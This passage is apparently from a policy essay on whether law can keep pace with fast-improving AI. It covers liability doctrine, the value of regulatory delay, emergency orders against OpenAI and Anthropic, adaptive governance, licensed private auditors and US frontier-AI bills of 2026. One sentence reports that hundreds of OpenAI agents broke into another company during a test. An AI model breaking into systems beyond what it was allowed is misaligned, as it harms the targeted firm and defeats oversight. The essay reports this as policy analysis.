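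If the UK agency is right, defenders don't have to invent anything or wait for a new law. If a government had started writing a rule when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and taken 18 months, it would have finished in October 2027, about 13 months after the attacks began to rise. The Dutch regulator's advice came three months before the rise and covered much of what organisations needed to do.

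However, advice helps only those who follow it, and the Japanese figures count breaches, not failed attempts. Suppose good security stops 95% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the number of attacks grows eightfold. A firm that had suffered ten successful attacks a year would suffer 80 if it did nothing, or four if it adopted good security (10 × 8 × 0.05). Even a firm that already had good security would go from one successful attack every two years to four a year.

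The agency's reassurance also covers only the attacks it had seen, and it may have missed new kinds of attack, which are harder to notice. Attackers can use an agent to try thousands of targets, while each small firm has to install its own updates, often without security staff. Suppliers can help by installing updates automatically, as they already do for many phones and browsers. That would be harder with software like OpenClaw, because its users choose when to update and how much of their computer the agent can reach.

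## Whether law must fall behind

Law doesn't always fall behind. The Dutch data protection authority warned the public about OpenClaw 79 days after the first change to its code, relying on a European privacy law that had applied since 2018. The claim that regulation must fail because AI changes quickly also depends on four disputed assumptions: that only new rules written for AI can help, that acting late always makes things worse, that AI is unlike anything the law has handled before, and that governments can't move any faster.

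### Old law that applies at once

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the best laws for governing AI already exist. Courts ask whether someone was careless, cheated a customer or published a damaging falsehood, whatever tool they used. In 1983 a Georgia court heard a case about a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Nobody had meant to insult the shop, but a careless mistake can still be libel. By the same reasoning, Dickinson thinks an AI company should pay if a defective design makes its chatbot defame someone, or if the company learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it.

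Fault is harder to prove when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The victim may never find out whether the cause was a line of code, the training data or several parts interacting. Courts have old ways of dealing with missing proof. In 1863 a man sued in an English court after a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window and hit him. Barrels rarely fall unless somebody has been careless, so the court presumed the dealer was at fault unless he could show otherwise. Similar reasoning let people sue Toyota over cars that accelerated suddenly, although their expert couldn't identify the exact fault in the software.

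Dickinson also describes a proposal by another legal scholar, Mihailis Diamantis, to call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all people and AI systems doing the same task. For example, if human drivers cause four crashes per million miles and AI drivers average two, a company whose cars cause three would be compared with a weighted average somewhere between two and four.

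| Share of miles that AI drives | Average crashes per million miles | Verdict on the company's cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 | Reasonable |
| 90% | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 | Negligent |

The standard gets stricter as the technology improves, even without new legislation. This is a good reason to think a legal rule does not have to describe a particular generation of models.

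But a law can apply at once and courts can still take years to decide a case. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued within weeks, and a Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour in May 2025, partly because OpenAI warned users that its chatbot made mistakes. By then OpenAI had released several newer models. The court could decide the case under existing law, but that took about two years, and an update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day.

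General law also works only if the victim can find the defendant and the defendant can pay. The teenager suing ClothOff had trouble delivering the court papers. A start-up with $1 million and no insurance can pay for only 1% of $100 million in damage. When nobody can prove fault, Dickinson would often leave the loss with the victim and rely on the victim's own insurance. That may be sensible for a car accident, but it is inadequate for an attack on a power grid.

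### What a regulator gains by waiting

Dickinson also worries that hurried laws are often bad. Early elevators frightened people, and legislators responded with detailed rules. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed elevator operators in cities with more than 50,000 people, which suited the operators' union. It is unclear why the law didn't protect passengers in smaller towns too.

Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows an idea from finance to explain why delay can be worth something. A company that owns the right to build a factory, but has no obligation to, can wait to see whether demand appears. Regulators have a similar option, since they can usually act later with better information. Waiting is the better choice when:

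chance the harm is real × harm suffered during the wait < chance it isn't real × cost of a needless rule

Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion, and there is a 40% chance that the harm it prevents is real. The government could wait a year to find out. If a real harm would do $5 billion of damage in that year, the expected damage from waiting is $2 billion (40% of $5 billion). Waiting would also save an expected $6 billion (60% of $10 billion), because the rule would be dropped if the harm turned out not to be real. The government should therefore wait. If the year's damage would be more than $15 billion, it should act now.

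Mass deployment of generative AI weakens the case for waiting to regulate it, because more harm is suffered during the wait. Fast improvement also weakens the case, because a year of evidence may describe a model that people have stopped using. And some harms can't be undone by any later rule. On the other hand, many of the feared harms may never happen, and needless rules also harm people.

The formula assumes that waiting brings information. If companies keep their incident records and test results to themselves, the government may know little more after a year of waiting. A cheap reporting rule can therefore make it safer to postpone an expensive rule. Rinehart seems to underrate this, though he says that detection matters more than prevention if the worry is human extinction. He also admits that an undecided regulator leaves companies uncertain, which is one reason large ones ask for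 federal rules.

The right side of the formula also depends on how easily a government can repeal a bad rule. If it could withdraw the $10 billion rule after a year, when only $2 billion had been spent, the right side would fall to $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion on the left, and acting now would be the better choice. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, suggest three ways to make a statute easier to correct. A sunset clause ends the law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays the law's start until, for example, the agency has staff who can check what companies send it. A compulsory review assesses whether the law reduced the harm.

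They don't expect legislators to use these tools much, and think statutes usually stay in force long after they should. Their example is a Californian flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and filled American homes with flame retardants that may be toxic. AI statutes have been less permanent so far. New York rewrote its RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they would have started. Most of these changes narrowed or delayed companies' duties, though, so tightening AI laws may still be hard.

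### How new the harms are

In *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, Barrington (2025) argues that technology companies benefit when people see AI as wholly new, even though fraud, harassment and false rumours are old. If politicians believe that AI is too broad and mysterious to regulate, they do nothing. Barrington, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, would rather divide the problem up and let nuclear regulators deal with AI in power stations and drug regulators with AI in drug discovery.

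One of her examples shows how quickly this can work. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that AI-generated voices counted as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law, which already banned most calls using such voices without the recipient's consent. The agency didn't need a new law from Congress, and it had begun studying AI calls the previous November. It later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million.

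The FCC could act because the 1991 law already described what the fake voice was used to do. Barrington accepts that the scale and speed of AI's harms are new, which is what the pacing argument is about. Her approach also has gaps where no existing regulator is in charge. She wrote in November 2025 that AI mostly augments what people do. Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. Hacking was already a crime, but no sector's regulator was responsible for supervising that test beforehand.

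### Delay as a political choice

In the United States, much of the delay seems to have come from politicians who didn't want to regulate. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) recalls that the Trump administration spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws. It changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

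Congress moved too. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but they also wanted to override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. AI didn't slow down in those months, but politicians had seen a frightening model, a series of incidents and an election in which many voters wanted tougher rules.

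Companies have tried to influence the result. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) mention reports in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

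Political obstacles can last as long as technical ones. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake will always lobby, and a legislature with two chambers will always need time to agree. But if these obstacles are the cause, the pacing problem comes from institutions, which people can change, rather than from the nature of the technology.

The better reply is that political will can't produce knowledge that nobody has. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes outside audits and evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on testing methods that don't yet exist. Even if Congress passed such a law tomorrow, it would have no way to measure the models. The lack of tests is itself partly political, because governments decide how much to spend on developing them.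 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the FDA spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs.

### Two orders that took effect within days

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's president issued the order alone, under an urgency procedure. It followed a leak of some users' data ten days earlier. The authority also objected that OpenAI had given no proper legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models, that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in response.

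In April the authority published a list of conditions. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for people who didn't want it to train on their data. OpenAI said correcting false statements was technically impossible at the time, but it let people ask it to delete false information about themselves. The full investigation took until December 2024 and ended with a €15 million fine, which OpenAI called disproportionate.

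The order also disrupted the work of people who had done nothing wrong. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Italians also turned to tools that hide a user's location, which made the block less effective.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July.

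| | Italy, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | European data protection law | Export controls |
| Stated reason | Published order listing several breaches | National security risks |
| Time off the market | About four weeks | 19 days |
| How it ended | OpenAI met conditions that anyone could read | Informal negotiations |

The American order was more powerful, because it took the models away from everyone, but it was much less transparent. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. Congress wrote export-control law mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and using it to decide which models Americans may use goes well beyond that purpose. An executive order from the same month expressly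 disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis published in October, concluded that the government had created one in practice.

Outsiders can't tell whether the June order was right. Perhaps the models were dangerous and Anthropic fixed them in 19 days, or perhaps officials overreacted and then backed down. The next company to train a similar model has no ruling to learn from. Italy's order was arguably clumsy, but every other developer could see from it what the authority wanted.

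Both governments acted quickly because they already had legal powers, the product ran on company servers and one company could carry out the order. The two cases also suggest that a regulator can avoid some of the drawbacks of acting quickly by publishing its reasons, setting conditions for lifting the order and investigating properly afterwards.

### Adaptive governance

Emergency orders can stop a product, but companies also need rules that last longer than a few weeks. Reuel and Undheim propose adaptive governance, in which a government plans from the start to revise its rules as evidence comes in. The idea comes from environmental management, where officials found that fixed rules worked poorly when ecosystems changed.

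They would set up committees inside government, with permanent AI officials who regularly invite outside experts to review the technology. The original law would set fixed dates for revision and include a shortened procedure for making a committee's recommendations binding. If METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace holds, models would advance in the six months between a committee's reviews about as much as they used to in 11 months. During an 18-month process, they would advance about as much as they used to in 34 months.

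Reuel and Undheim also suggest that governments make AI investors devote perhaps 3% of their spending to governance and safety. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and 3% of that is about $300 million, or 30 times CAISI's annual budget.

This approach deals with fast improvement. It does nothing special about small, anonymous builders, and it helps with mass deployment only if a committee can act between its scheduled reviews. Reuel and Undheim list four risks themselves:

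| Risk | Their suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Hasty rules leave gaps in oversight | Review by outside boards |
| Officials don't think hard enough | Set periods for deeper analysis and public consultation |
| Companies can't predict the rules | Published timetables, trial runs and transition periods |
| Industry captures the process | Independent experts with public funding |

The remedies are reasonable, but nearly all of them take time, so a government that adopted every one might end up with a process almost as slow as the one it was trying to replace. Frequent revision also favours whoever has the resources to attend every meeting. A large AI company can send lawyers and engineers to a review every six months, while a parents' group may manage one every few years.

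Evidence that adaptive governance works for AI is thin. Reuel and Undheim point to the Covid-19 pandemic and climate policy, but officials there had daily case counts or decades of measurements to guide them. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes to medical devices is a closer precedent, but only for products with a narrow task. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold but had not done so by December 2026, although much more efficient models had appeared. Anthropic revises its safety policy every few months, and one revision removed its commitment to pause. A government would at least have to explain such a change publicly.

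### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments will never hire enough engineers to keep up, however often they revise their rules. They propose that the government set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every car maker would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on price and convenience but not by being lenient, because any regulator that missed the target could lose its licence.

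Competition is supposed to give private regulators a reason to invest in better tools. A regulator might, for instance, continuously analyse data from cars and order a software change when the risk of accidents rises. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a similar case for licensing private verifiers of frontier models. Verifiers have to invent tests and reinvent them as models improve, and so far only a few small organisations, such as METR, do this work.

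The plan could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Some examine the training data, some test the finished system, and one uses panels of ordinary people. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusts, so a company could choose one that several countries accept instead of satisfying a different agency in each.

This design best suits an industry with many makers. If 1,000 firms sold hiring software, the government would supervise five or ten private regulators, each responsible for 100 to 200 firms. The design wouldn't reach an anonymous operator who never hires a regulator. Hadfield and Clark also warn that competition will fail if only two or three companies make a kind of AI, which is roughly the situation at the frontier. A private regulator that depends on OpenAI for a third of its income will find it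 hard to be strict with OpenAI.

The regulated companies are therefore the most likely to capture this system, since they choose and pay their regulators. Hadfield and Clark discuss two such failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors, gave high ratings to bad investments. Before the 737 MAX crashes, aviation regulators delegated work to Boeing without enough money or staff to supervise it. In both cases the government had stopped watching closely, and Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on governments continuing to watch. Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI when the proposal appeared, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.

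Several technology executives prefer a looser version. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces federal laws and answers to a government agency. Even with that backing, the campaign group Better Markets sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI body without a law and an agency behind it would probably be weaker.

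Nobody has tried a full regulatory market for AI. California will soon start licensing independent organisations that verify AI risks, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, so some evidence may be available in a few years.

### The American proposals of late 2026

The bills before Congress combine parts of these designs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones, each of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes several others.

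| Proposal | Who checks or sets standards | Main power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block release; limit the pace of development | Emergency powers almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Not given |
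| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | Independent verifiers | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Not given |
| Senator Kelly's framework | Federal science, health and security agencies | Require safeguards that match a model's hazard level | Standards within six months |
| Expert report for Governor Newsom | Auditors licensed by California | Order the shutdown of a dangerous model | Continuous auditing |

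None of these was law in early December. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft, and its sponsors asked for comments when they published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes".

The SAFE AI Act's weakest point, as Hashim and colleagues say, is the 18-month delay between the law passing and testing starting inside companies. In that time, AI would advance about as much as it used to in three years. The delay does give a new regulator time to hire people, and the act's emergency powers cover some of the gap. Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has similar powers. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies,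 according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

#### An expert agency

A specialised agency could respond to fast improvement without asking Congress for a new law each time, and the power to block releases would let it act before mass deployment. The agency would do little about small teams, except by stopping a large developer from publishing model weights that those teams could use.

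Expert agencies have a mixed record. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have made dangerous products much safer, but they are slow. The average FDA rule in the GAO's study took seven years. Industry can capture an agency by supplying the information it relies on and hiring its staff, and a president can capture one too. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would be even closer to the White House. Kornbluh would give the agency its own source of funding and specific duties that it couldn't ignore.

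#### Deadlines with automatic defaults

Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline, because a deadline means little without a consequence. Her precedent is a law on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hundreds of kinds of waste, and it banned burying any waste that had no standard by 8 May 1990. Companies that might have lobbied for delay now needed the agency to finish, and it issued the last group of standards on time. Two years later a court struck down parts of the rule that set those last standards, so the agency had sacrificed some quality for speed.

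This is probably the best evidence that a legislature can make an agency hurry. A deadline addresses the problem of fast improvement only for the first version of a rule, unless Congress also sets deadlines for updates. Whoever benefits from the default that applies until the rule is finished has a reason to delay it. If the default bans new frontier models, developers will help the agency finish, while people who want AI stopped may sue to hold it up. If the default lets companies follow their own safety policies, developers gain from every month the agency is late.

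Kelly's framework would give agencies only six months to define hazard levels for AI, much like the safety levels laboratories use for germs. By comparison, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 allows 360 days merely to recommend a plan for federal oversight, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. Under Kelly's framework, a model that became more dangerous would move up a level and need stronger safeguards without any change to the law. But someone would still have to measure the danger, and METR took more than six months just to replace its old tests with harder ones.

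#### Continuous auditing

Continuous auditing mainly addresses rapid improvement. Newsom's experts would have state-licensed auditors oversee the largest labs, and the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. Neither helps with thousands of small firms, because there aren't enough qualified people, and there may not be enough even for frontier developers. The White House's SI Force has given those developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, but only a few organisations have experience of this work.

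METR's time at Anthropic is some evidence that this can work, but METR was there by invitation. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. In September a coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for compulsory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government, not the companies. Government-assigned auditors would have less reason to please the company, though they might want to work there later.

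#### Slowing AI down

The law doesn't have to speed up as much if a government can slow the technology down, an idea that most accounts of the pacing problem leave out. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them. It could also require a minimum of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban recursive self-improvement outright.

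A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method. A company accused of going twice as fast as the law allowed could therefore produce a credible calculation showing that it had hardly sped up. Human oversight is also difficult to measure, since a researcher can approve an agent's plan without understanding it.

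Computing power is easier to count, but limiting it may slow progress less than you would expect. In Cotra's example, progress had doubled from two units a year to four, three of them from better methods. If CAISI froze training compute and research continued as before, progress would fall to three units a year, still 1.5 times the old pace. To slow it further, the limit would also have to cover the computing power companies use for experiments. An American limit would leave foreign developers free to continue, which could narrow the lead over them that gives defenders time to prepare.
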